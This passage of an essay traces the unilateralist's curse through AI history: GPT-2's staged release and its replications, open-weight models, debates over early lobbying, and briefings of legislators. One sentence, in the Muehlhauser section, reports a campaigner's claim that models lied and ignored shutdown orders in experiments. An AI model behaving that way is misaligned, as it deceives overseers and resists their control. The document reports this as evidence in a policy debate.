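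Other groups mostly followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, decided not to release the large GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also decided not to release the large versions of Grover, a similar model they had built to study fake news. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size copy.

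### Connor Leahy's reversal

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to releasing a full-size copy of GPT-2. In early June 2019 he announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and would release it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest version then available from OpenAI. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the copy had taken him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme had lent him the specialised chips, which were the expensive part, without requiring formal qualifications.

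Leahy's plan put the burden of proof on the people who wanted restraint, because he would have gone ahead if nobody had answered within about three and a half weeks. The discounting rule would have put the burden on him instead. But he announced his plan before acting on it, and in a long essay on 6 June he asked for arguments that could prove him wrong, so objections could still change the outcome.

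On 13 June, Leahy published a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, in which he announced that he would not release his copy of GPT-2 and thanked everyone who had helped him reach that conclusion. In an accompanying *Addendum*, he reported that, with OpenAI's help, he had found his copy to be much worse than the original. They compared the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that a model's predictions leave open, so lower is better. Leahy's copy scored 43.79 on one standard collection of text, where GPT-2 scored 18.67, and 109.47 on another, where GPT-2 scored 8.63. He now doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. His own tests had misled him, partly because he had let training data mix with test data, and he admitted that he had lost his nerve and acted rashly.

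Leahy held the model back despite its poor quality. He thought its faults were easy to fix, so somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and save a good deal of computing. He also thought releasing it would undermine his overall message, and added that his main arguments didn't depend on how powerful the model was. Judging by that remark and the essay's title, he had changed his mind both about GPT-2 and about how an outsider should treat a developer's request for caution.

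The episode is a good example of deliberation as a remedy for the curse. Leahy had been wrong about a matter of fact, and he found out because he talked to the only organisation that could make the comparison. But it is only one example, and Leahy had asked to be corrected. The episode also did not turn him against open publication in general. He later helped to found EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working to open source AI research, and then Conjecture, an AI safety company.

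### The Brown University copy

Later in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They had adapted Grover's code, and their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test collections. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Google's research programme supplied the computing, as it had for Leahy, and Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues noted that this did not mean Google endorsed their views.

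They gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but two students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it, so a great many other people could too. Second, models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text such models generate, so defenders needed access to one.

The ease of copying can't justify a release by itself. Suppose five other groups each have a 15.9% chance of publishing the same model. The chance that at least one does is 57.8%, so a sixth group's release makes a difference only 42.2% of the time. This reduces the release's expected harm and expected benefit in the same proportion, so a release that was harmful on balance before counting the other groups is still harmful on balance.

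The argument about defence could reverse the balance. If malicious people are copying the model in private, the public already bears the harm, and publication mostly helps those trying to limit it. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own final release in November, saying it wanted to make GPT-2's outputs easier to detect. But it had already given the full model privately to researchers at the University of Texas who were studying detection. How much full publication helped defenders depends on how many of them OpenAI would otherwise have left out.

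The students had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors and failed, but they wanted to ask about technical details, not whether to publish. OpenAI also complained that it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation about unreleased work. Leahy withheld his model after talking to OpenAI, while the students published theirs without such a conversation. Contact may explain the difference, although the students had an argument for release that a conversation might not have changed.

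### How closely the case fits the curse

The Brown release was unilateralist in the structural sense. Several groups had the means to publish a full-size model and almost all of them had declined, but one publication was enough to make such a model permanently available, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. After August, OpenAI's refusal to publish did little to stop anyone who wanted a model of that size from getting one. Everyone involved also claimed to be acting for the public good, but they disagreed about whether release would serve it.

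The model's assumption that actors judge independently did not fully hold here. OpenAI had been talking to the other groups, and by its own account Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted staged approaches similar to its own. Their restraint therefore partly reflected OpenAI's judgment, which gave Gokaslan and Cohen less reason to defer to it than the number of groups would suggest. The assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it also failed in part, because Leahy's copy was defective.

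### OpenAI's own decision

OpenAI had acted on its own judgment too. Synced (2019), a technology publication, called withholding the code and training data an "unusual step." OpenAI thanked eleven people, including some of its own staff and outside scholars of law and AI policy, for commenting on drafts of the announcement, but that does not establish that anyone outside the company could have changed the decision. No regulator had authority over it. OpenAI hoped its experiment would help the field develop publication norms, which other disciplines such as biotechnology had long debated.

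OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2 was procedurally nearly as unilateral as the decisions that followed. It was structurally different because OpenAI could delay publication but not veto it, since any capable group remained free to go ahead. For researchers without the skill or money to build a copy, though, the delay felt much like a veto, because they could study the full model only if OpenAI chose them as partners.

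Withholding was also reversible. OpenAI could publish the model at any time, and did so in November, but neither Leahy nor the students could have withdrawn a release. Keeping the choice open meant that most researchers couldn't use the best version for nine months.

The charge of unilateralism applies better to the paper OpenAI published in February. The paper showed every other laboratory that a model more than ten times the size of its predecessor, trained on more than ten times the data, would acquire these abilities. It contained enough detail for an undergraduate to attempt a copy within a few months, and nobody could take it back. OpenAI wrote that the underlying innovations were so central to AI research that controlling them would mean slowing the whole field. It decided against that, so it could restrict the finished model for a while but not the knowledge of how to make one.

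### The hydrogen bomb precedent

Bostrom and colleagues discuss one precedent, the publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism by *The Progressive*. Like the Brown students, the magazine's staff were outsiders. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa acquire the bomb, but believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that weakening it justified that risk. Their success, like the students', supported part of their case, because if a magazine's staff can piece a secret together, a determined government probably can too.

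The magazine's decision is easier to defend than the students' in one respect, however. A reader who has learned how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industry to build one, and other countries can watch for both. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has a working model, so there are fewer chances to prevent harm if publication turns out to be a mistake. But a hydrogen bomb is far more dangerous than GPT-2, and the case against the students depends on how much harm their model could do.

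### What OpenAI found about misuse

When it released the full model on 5 November, OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions and no actual cases.

Tests of what the model could do were less reassuring. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and these produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in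 August that a useful system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, because even a low error rate produces many mistakes at scale. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence than it first appears. A full-size model had been public only since late August, so most of the nine months of observation concerned smaller versions. Successful fake text is also hard to count, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. If there really was little misuse, staged release may have prevented some, or there may have been little to prevent. OpenAI leaned towards a version of the second explanation, expecting misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

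The February worry thus looks exaggerated about GPT-2 itself but reasonable about where the technology was heading. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, looked back on the decision after five years. Clark compared the problem to financial trading, where someone may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. An early warning can also do harm, since people who remember a false alarm may ignore the next one. OpenAI argued, however, that the process was a useful rehearsal. It stuck to its schedule in November, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staging and the research partnerships worth repeating.

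### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

Staged release works only while the developer controls the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Sharing a model with partners is a sensible way to consult them, but it also lets more people release it. If 50 people have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that somebody will is about 39%.

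By June 2024, according to Willison, anyone could train a model in GPT-2's class for around $20, and much larger ones were openly available. In 2025 and 2026 people could download capable models from many developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI itself published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is more than seventy times the size of GPT-2.

This abundance changes the answer to the first of the six questions. A company that releases one more model of a kind already in circulation does not settle anything, so it makes little sense to call the release unilateralist on structural grounds. The charge has force when a release would give the public an ability that no downloadable model yet provides, and other developers are keeping the weights of such a model private. Even then, the curse explains little if the company's motive is commercial. The Middlebury experiment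 is relevant to measuring the new ability because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. A developer therefore needs to know what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards.

Comparing each release with what is already available has a weakness that was visible in 2019. On the Cornell researchers' ten-point credibility scale, GPT-2 scored 6.07 at 355 million parameters, 6.72 at 774 million and 6.91 at full size. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, which was sensible for a single step. But if many developers each compare their model with the last one published, downloadable models may become far more dangerous without any single release looking decisive. A fixed limit on the capabilities of downloadable models would avoid this, but developers would have to agree on it before one of them exceeded it.

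## Advice against early lobbying on AI, 2017 to 2022

A limit that binds every developer would probably require a law, but in the late 2010s many people who studied AI strategy thought it was too early to lobby for laws. Carrick Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, reported a "wide consensus" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should act or propose concrete policy prematurely. He wrote for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, but was writing in a personal capacity.

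### What Flynn advised

Flynn advised against early lobbying mainly because he thought it was still unclear which policies were right. His examples were whether governments should set up national AI laboratories, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He also did not trust rules of thumb from other fields. Thoughtful people had suggested to him that openness, antitrust law, government regulation and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might turn out to be bad in the case of AI, while invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might turn out to be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them very counter-intuitive.

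His other reason was that early mistakes would be hard to correct. Campaigners who have just won a law will struggle to pass its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He didn't mention the unilateralist's curse, but it would do a lot of damage in the field he described, where errors of judgment are large and there are few chances to reverse them.

He allowed three exceptions. Governments could safely fund safety research, commit themselves to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries and open to all. Miles Brundage, one of twelve people who commented on drafts, warned that a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject. Brundage thought governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections, but he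 didn't know which would work better, and he doubted that any detailed proposal would be robust so early.

Flynn urged people to seek influential jobs in government so that they could act at short notice once researchers had worked out what to ask for. He was therefore asking a fairly large group of ambitious people to hold positions of influence without yet using them to push for particular policies.

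The breadth of the consensus is hard to judge. Flynn recorded several of his reviewers' disagreements in endnotes, but none of those reviewers disputed that the consensus existed, and neither did a reader who argued against it at length. This is decent evidence about a small circle, but weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", but most of it is career advice, so it is unclear whether Flynn changed his mind about early lobbying.

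### Elon Musk and the governors

About ten weeks before Flynn's post, Elon Musk publicly asked American politicians to regulate AI. On 15 July 2017, he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Musk argued that regulation usually arrives years after the harm, once the public has protested and companies have stopped resisting. He said this delay had been tolerable for cars, aircraft and food, which could not threaten civilisation as a whole, but that with AI, regulating it only after the harm would be too late.

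According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk also said that companies have to race to build AI because a competitor that has it will crush one that doesn't, and that only a regulator can tell all of them to pause at once. He could be right that government is the way out of a race between companies, and Flynn could also be right to fear that hasty policy might start one, presumably between countries.

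Many experts disliked the speech. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called Musk's concern a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons and preferred educating the public to creating a regulator. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, thought machines as smart as people were probably at least 50 years away, but he wanted governments to start regulating biased algorithms and autonomous weapons immediately. The writer Martin Ford took the danger seriously but said the United States must not fall behind China. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, suggested regulating the self-driving system on Musk's own Teslas.

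These critics objected to what Musk had said, and none complained that he had spoken without his peers' agreement. One would expect that complaint if the norm Flynn described had been widely shared.

People who worked on extinction risk were friendlier to Musk's proposal. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, pointed out that reporters had overlooked part of it. Musk wanted an agency that would first try to understand the state of AI and only then make rules. They recommended helping policymakers understand the technology before arguing over whether regulation would be good or bad. They also cited the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines signed by Musk and more than 1,200 AI researchers, one of which calls for a "constructive and healthy exchange"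 between researchers and policymakers.

So an actor who wanted to defer to the field's norms in 2017 would have found two. Both allowed for delay in writing detailed rules, but they differed over whether telling officials about the danger was itself risky. Flynn's consensus looks much narrower on that question than on concrete proposals.

### Whether advocacy can be unilateralist

Musk could not regulate anything, and the governors were free to ignore him. On one view, this means his advocacy was not unilateral, because an advocate only offers reasons and a public body makes the decision.

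The model of the curse gives this view some support, because it makes letting anyone lobby look like a rather good arrangement. Suppose that five people could each propose a law whose true value is −1, and that each does so if their own estimate is favourable. The chance that at least one of them proposes it is 57.8%. A legislature then judges the proposal independently. It is as fallible as any one of the five, so it wrongly approves the law 15.9% of the time. The chance that the harmful law passes is therefore 0.578 × 0.159, or 9.2%, compared with 15.9% if one person decided alone. If the law is good (V* = +1), somebody will almost certainly propose it, and the legislature will approve it 84% of the time.

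This filter depends on the legislature's errors being independent of the lobbyist's. Legislators who are new to a subject may adopt the analysis of whoever explains it to them. If they adopt it completely, their vote filters nothing, and the chance of a harmful law goes back up to 57.8%. A lobbyist who loses can also return the following year. If the legislature judges the law afresh in each of five sessions, with independent errors, the chance that it passes the law at least once is again 57.8%, so a single persistent lobbyist can recreate the curse over time. This would matter less if legislatures readily repealed their mistakes, but Flynn doubted that they would.

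On the other view, the initiative is drawing officials' attention to AI rather than passing a law, because one advocate can draw that attention alone and others cannot easily undo it. Officials may then respond in ways the advocate never requested. For example, a senator who hears that AI could end civilisation may conclude that his country should get it first.

This view fits the structural sense of "unilateralist" better when officials don't already know what they are being told. Musk was repeating a warning he had given many times in public, about a technology governments were already discussing, so one more speech could hardly determine whether they paid attention. Someone who privately shows a minister an unpublished result that no other adviser has seen has much more power to determine that.

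### Would attention start a race?

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, offers some simple games that help with the fear of a race. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people too readily assume that countries developing AI are in an arms race. In her version of an arms race, each of two players may build at a cost of 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then always the better choice. But suppose that, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, which is 10 units each. A player's average payoffs become:

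| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

It now pays to do whatever the rival does. Both players can safely hold back, as long as each expects the other to.

With the same payoffs, the best choice depends on the probability of disaster. Below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the rival does, and the game is still an arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each should copy the other. Above 90%, neither should build. Grace stressed that her numbers were made up, and real thresholds would differ, perhaps greatly. But the games show why drawing attention to AI could either start a race or prevent one. An advocate who convinces officials that AI will be powerful, but not that it is dangerous, pushes them towards building. If officials in both countries come to believe in the danger, they have a reason to stop.

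Advocates have less control over which part of their message officials believe than over the message itself. This is a reason to describe AI carefully to governments, and it is a much stronger objection to a clumsy briefing than to a clear one. People raised the same fear in 2024 about an essay that called for a government AI project.

### Joseph Rotblat's conversation

Bostrom et al. write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues after war broke out in 1939. If they are right, a scientist with no political power started a weapons programme by talking, which is a strong reason to treat advocacy as unilateralist.

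In late November 1939 Rotblat suggested to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and head of the Liverpool laboratory where he worked, that an effective bomb would need a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons. Rotblat thought that Chadwick had hardly responded, and he left discouraged. A few days later Chadwick came to find him to discuss the necessary experiments. Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, considers it unclear whether Chadwick got the idea from Rotblat or already had it. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Joseph Rotblat*, adds that Chadwick gave Rotblat two assistants and said that they would work systematically and in secret. By 5 December Chadwick was writing to the head of the government's scientific research department about whether a bomb was feasible.

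The British government had heard about uranium well before this. In April 1939 French physicists raised the possibility of a chain reaction in *Nature*. The same month, two British Nobel laureates worried that Germany might get uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and their concerns reached the defence authorities. Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser on air warfare, put the odds against a bomb at about 100,000 to 1, but the government still commissioned some experiments.

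The decisive push came from Birmingham, where in March 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates for uranium had run to tonnes. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they were alarmed that German scientists might be thinking along the same lines and felt it their duty to inform the government. Their memorandum reached Tizard, who had a committee set up to investigate. Rotblat's measurements at Liverpool then contributed to the committee's 1941 report, which helped persuade the Americans to press ahead.

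The phrase "unilaterally triggered" is therefore too strong. Rotblat helped start the research at one of several universities, and if he had kept silent, Frisch and Peierls would presumably still have written their memorandum about four months later. Britain might have gone without some useful measurements, but his silence could not have kept the subject from the government.

The case gives some support to the view that persuasion leaves the decision with others. Chadwick could have refused to do the experiments, and Tizard's scepticism shows that officials did not believe everything physicists told them. A team in London had given up on a chain reaction in natural uranium by February 1940, and it took better evidence to change people's minds.

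Later events support the other view. Rotblat wanted a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. In 1944, by his own account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the project's whole purpose was to subdue the Russians. That November, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave at once, and the project continued without him. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained the British committee's report, which helped to start the Soviet programme. Fear of a race with Germany had contributed to a race with the Soviet Union, which the people who had raised the alarm could not stop.

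Consulting his peers would probably not have done much to prevent the error Rotblat later regretted. Frisch, Peierls and many others shared his fear of a German bomb, so a vote among physicists who knew about fission might well have favoured telling the government.

### What waiting costs

One reader replied to Flynn in 2017 that waiting has downsides which the consensus ignored. The reader, who mentioned having an inside view of policymaking, agreed that early decisions can lock in later ones, but saw this as a reason to be there when the early ones were made. The reader argued that if careful people stayed silent, others who cared less about rigour or public welfare would propose their own policies and build the reputations and contacts that bring influence later. China had just published a national AI strategy, Vladimir Putin had spoken about AI's strategic importance, and Washington think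 tanks were hiring. The reader expected policy to be made whether or not AI strategists spoke up, and thought their silence would lead to "the implementation of less considered policy".

The reader also saw advantages in acting early. Officials tend to stick with the first frame they are given, so it would be better if they saw AI as a safety problem before they saw it as a source of military advantage. A public proposal attracts critics, who improve it. People can also learn from reversible early mistakes while the stakes are still low. The reader was not calling for immediate action, but wanted AI strategists to decide how much uncertainty they would tolerate, and conceded that strategists might not know in advance which mistakes were reversible.

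This reply challenges the assumption, in the model of the curse, that nothing happens if everybody refrains. The assumption is roughly true of publishing a secret, but false of a subject that politicians are going to take up anyway. In that case, a norm that only conscientious people obey changes who speaks to the politicians more than whether anyone does. The reply is weaker if officials would otherwise have stayed uninterested for years, and in 2017 it was hard to know whether they would.

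Other readers doubted that research alone would ever produce the clarity Flynn was waiting for. One, who knew the medical establishment from the inside, predicted that ten clever effective altruists theorising about it would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. This reader argued that governments are just as complicated, so researchers would have to deal with them to learn what works. Another suggested trying policies and learning from the results, but admitted that some mistakes could be very hard to correct.

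### "Defection" and who "we" are

By 2022 a related taboo had developed around slowing AI down. In December of that year, Grace wrote that people worried about extinction, at least in her part of the field, had mostly dismissed the idea without much thought. She didn't have a strong view on whether any particular measure was wise, but she thought the default answer should be "probably" instead of "of course not".

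One objection she had heard was that campaigning for slower progress would be "defecting" against the researchers who build AI, many of whom were friends of people in AI safety. In game theory, to defect is to break off cooperation for one's own advantage. She also quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

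Grace replied that asking AI researchers to be careful is cooperative, because they don't want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at 5 to 10%. Campaigning wouldn't violate a right of theirs, since they have no right to endanger everyone else. If the worry is that researchers might retaliate, she wrote, people should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect". Punishment is a prediction that somebody could check, while talk of defecting makes one side's ordinary advocacy sound dishonourable.

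She was also irritated by loose talk of what "we" should do. Speakers usually meant the AI safety community or the United States, and they gave up when they saw no good option for that group. But even if a campaign by safety researchers would damage their friendships with AI companies, many people outside the field also have a stake in AI and could campaign without betraying anyone. Similarly, if the United States would accept limits but fears that China would not, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

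This is a better answer to the reproach than to the statistical argument. A call for slower AI could be honourable and still be a mistake, and the more people are free to make it, the more likely someone is to make it too early. But Grace does change who counts as a peer. If the relevant group is everyone with a stake in AI, the restraint of a few dozen strategists who read each other's work is weak evidence that an appeal to the public would do harm.

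To show that societies often slow down valuable technologies, she cited American regulators' ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, shows that restraint is possible, but also that a cautious rule can survive for decades despite doing great harm, which is what Flynn feared.

### Luke Muehlhauser's change of position

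Luke Muehlhauser, who had commented on Flynn's draft, went on to lead AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In 2021 he still thought it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with experienced people, and they disagreed even about whether faster AI progress made catastrophe more or less likely. He suspected that there was less consensus than a few years earlier, possibly because more people had joined the field. Much like Flynn, he advised people to build skills and credibility early and be ready when the important decisions came.

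Flynn had wanted people to wait until the strategic picture was clear, but he gave no test for when it would be clear enough, and four years of research had not produced agreement. If agreement never comes, a norm of waiting for it blocks good proposals along with bad ones.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that "much has changed". He now listed a dozen measures that he thought would probably reduce the risk, including licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety testing, mandatory incident reporting, and a way to quickly shut down large computing clusters. He generally thought the United States regulated too much. But half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and he believed this justified ambitious regulation.

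He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that nobody had worked them out in enough detail for immediate use. He published them partly because many people had been asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI. The main changes were that he would now make proposals despite this much uncertainty and that more people wanted to hear them. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, and said that the opinions were his own. Within months, other advocates were taking their own proposals to lawmakers.

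A footnote to the same post gives some support to Flynn's side. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had weakly favoured government subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, because they might bring powerful AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. Congress approved large subsidies for chip manufacturing in July 2022. An advocate who campaigned for them that spring, and whose views changed as Muehlhauser's did, would have regretted it within a year, after the law had passed.

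Some later advocates thought that even Muehlhauser's tentative tone was out of date. In 2025 a campaigner for AI legislation in the United States argued that radical uncertainty excuses inaction only at the very beginning of a field. It would have been premature for Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, to lobby for biodiversity laws, because scientists in his day still disagreed about what made species different, but no one today needs more theory before protecting wetlands. The campaigner thought AI had passed the same point, since researchers could explain why training may give a system unintended goals and had observed models lying and ignoring orders to shut down in experiments. The campaigner also argued that anyone who still opposed all regulation should name a specific drawback that outweighed the benefit, and that waiting would not make laws easier to write, because the technology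 was changing faster every year.

The comparison is more convincing about the danger than about the remedy. A legislator can know that a system may acquire bad goals without knowing whether licensing, liability or a treaty would help, and Muehlhauser changed his mind about subsidies when he already took the danger seriously. The campaigner answered that the modest policies proposed mostly require a developer to get a second opinion before deploying a very expensive model, and that such a requirement is hard to regret. This is plausible for audits and incident reports, but less so for measures that would be difficult to undo, such as a national AI project.

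*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their own capacity. Musk proposed a similar order to the governors, with understanding first and rules later. Winter and Bullock share Flynn's concern about locking in a mistake, but they do not advise advocates to wait before asking governments to prepare.

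## Briefing lawmakers without the field's agreement, 2023 to 2026

In May and June 2023, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Orpheus held about 50 to 70 meetings on the risks of AI with congressional staff in Washington. Muehlhauser had published his list of policy ideas weeks earlier, and the norm of waiting was weakening but still had some influence. One prominent person in AI governance told Orpheus not to hold the meetings, and rumours later spread that he had acted in a "unilateralist" way.

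### The 2023 meetings

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus describes how the trip came about. That March he had begun working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, including a reply to a federal agency's public request for comments on AI accountability. While sketching a body to oversee frontier AI, he began to wonder what policymakers would think of it. The vast majority of the governance people he asked had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had spoken to them had not raised AI risk.

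He consulted 10 to 20 people. Most told him that outreach seemed important and neglected, but confusing. Several told him to go, especially if he used certain tactics. The prominent objector explicitly told him not to go. He then asked CAIS whether he could go, and CAIS approved. It had not asked him to make the trip, which he regarded as his own project.

He had little policy experience and knew that handling the meetings badly could do harm. He prepared by reading histories of Congress and rehearsing with policymakers he already knew, asking them for blunt criticism. He planned to hold only a few meetings at first and continue if they went reasonably well.

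The opinions of Orpheus's advisers settle very little about whether the trip was a good idea. If it was, with V* = +1 in the model of the curse, and the advisers judged it independently, the chance that at least one of ten would think it harmful is 82%, and with twenty advisers it is 97%. One firm objection is therefore to be expected even to a good plan. But if the trip was a bad idea by the same amount, two or three of the advisers would probably have favoured it anyway, so a few endorsements aren't strong evidence either. The most common answer was that the question was confusing, which suggests that errors of judgment were large, and the curse does the most damage when they are. Still, letting the one objector decide would have given that person a veto.

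He got the meetings by cold email. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. People thanked him for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is, though he had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction. About one office in ten told him its member might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. A few staffers introduced him to members of Congress, and he met two. He counted only about four people who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, and he thought finding these allies was probably most of what the trip achieved. He also pointed out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, so their warmth was hard to interpret.

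The case for calling this unilateralist in the structural sense is weak. Nobody he met could pass a law at his request. He was also meeting an existing demand for information, since AI was so popular in Washington that spring that he doubted he could have got as many meetings on any other subject. The procedural case isn't much stronger, because his employer had agreed, anyone may write to Congress, and the field had no body that could have given or refused permission.

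Readers mostly questioned Orpheus's approach rather than his right to brief lawmakers. One, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, praised the account but noticed that it never mentioned congressional committees or their chairs, who largely decide which bills advance. This reader thought the least influential members were the easiest to reach, and that their staff's job was to make as many visitors as possible feel heard. Orpheus agreed that committees matter a great deal to anyone pushing a particular bill. Another reader, astonished that so few people in AI governance had ever spoken to a staffer, asked what those people did all day. Orpheus answered that they mostly did research, and that the community probably still put too much into it and too little into outreach.

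The version of Orpheus's account that was online in May 2024 includes a passage missing from the current one. He wrote there that he should have set down his reasoning, the people he had consulted, and the benefits and risks he knew of, and then sent the document to some effective altruists. He did not think he had been unilateralist, and the rumours had made him sad, but he thought a written record would have avoided misunderstandings. He said a friend who was founding the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group, had done this well. The reader with experience of Washington responded to the idea of circulating such a document with "internally screaming", and somebody else asked what that meant. The reader presumably feared that a memo about influencing Congress would reach people it wasn't written for.

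### "Unilateralist" as a reproach

In May 2024 Orpheus complained more broadly that people in core effective altruism circles had branded groups "unilateralist" when they criticised AI companies or urged outreach to policymakers, and had amplified real doubts about those groups. Zach Stein-Perlman, another writer on AI governance, replied that most of the criticism of one such group, Conjecture, was legitimate. Conjecture, an AI safety company co-founded by Connor Leahy, had become known for advocacy as well as research.

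Both claims could be true. Orpheus had conceded that some of the doubts were real, and a fair criticism can still spread further because its target has annoyed people. Testing whether that happened would require comparing Conjecture with groups that had similar faults but stayed on good terms with the companies, which neither man's recollections make possible.

Both spoke as insiders. Orpheus could describe his own trip first-hand. He said the culture in Washington was too dismissive of newcomers and discouraged him and his peers from saying plainly what they believed. He thought the concerns behind that culture were broadly correct. But people had used the word about him, so he had a personal stake in whether it was fair. Stein-Perlman's verdict depends on his reading of the criticisms, and someone who found them less convincing would have no reason to accept it.

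Open Philanthropy, the funder where Muehlhauser worked, has addressed a related suspicion that it frowned on criticism of AI companies. Some months after the exchange about Conjecture, Muehlhauser posted examples, gathered by a colleague, of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising frontier developers. After a reader questioned some of the names, he conceded that the list had wrongly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that people could criticise the companies and still receive grants. But the list, which he called a "convenience sample", can't show how many critics were turned down or why.

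*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a volunteer's account of a conference held by PauseAI, a grassroots movement that wants to halt frontier AI. Online comments about the group had led the volunteer to expect worse, and its commitment to non-violence and proposal for a treaty between the United States and China came as a pleasant surprise. This is one person's impression, from someone willing to attend, but it fits Orpheus's suspicion that a group's reputation can be worse than its conduct.

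Hornbein's demand that critics name a specific harm is useful here. If Conjecture had misled people or run a bad campaign, its critics could say so, and Conjecture could answer. Calling the group "unilateralist" adds little to such a complaint and suggests that it needed permission, which nobody in the field could give.

### ControlAI's direct approach

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has done what Orpheus did for two months, but on a much larger scale. Its staff write to legislators, meet them, and tell them outright that AI could cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in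 the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two team members led most of the briefings.

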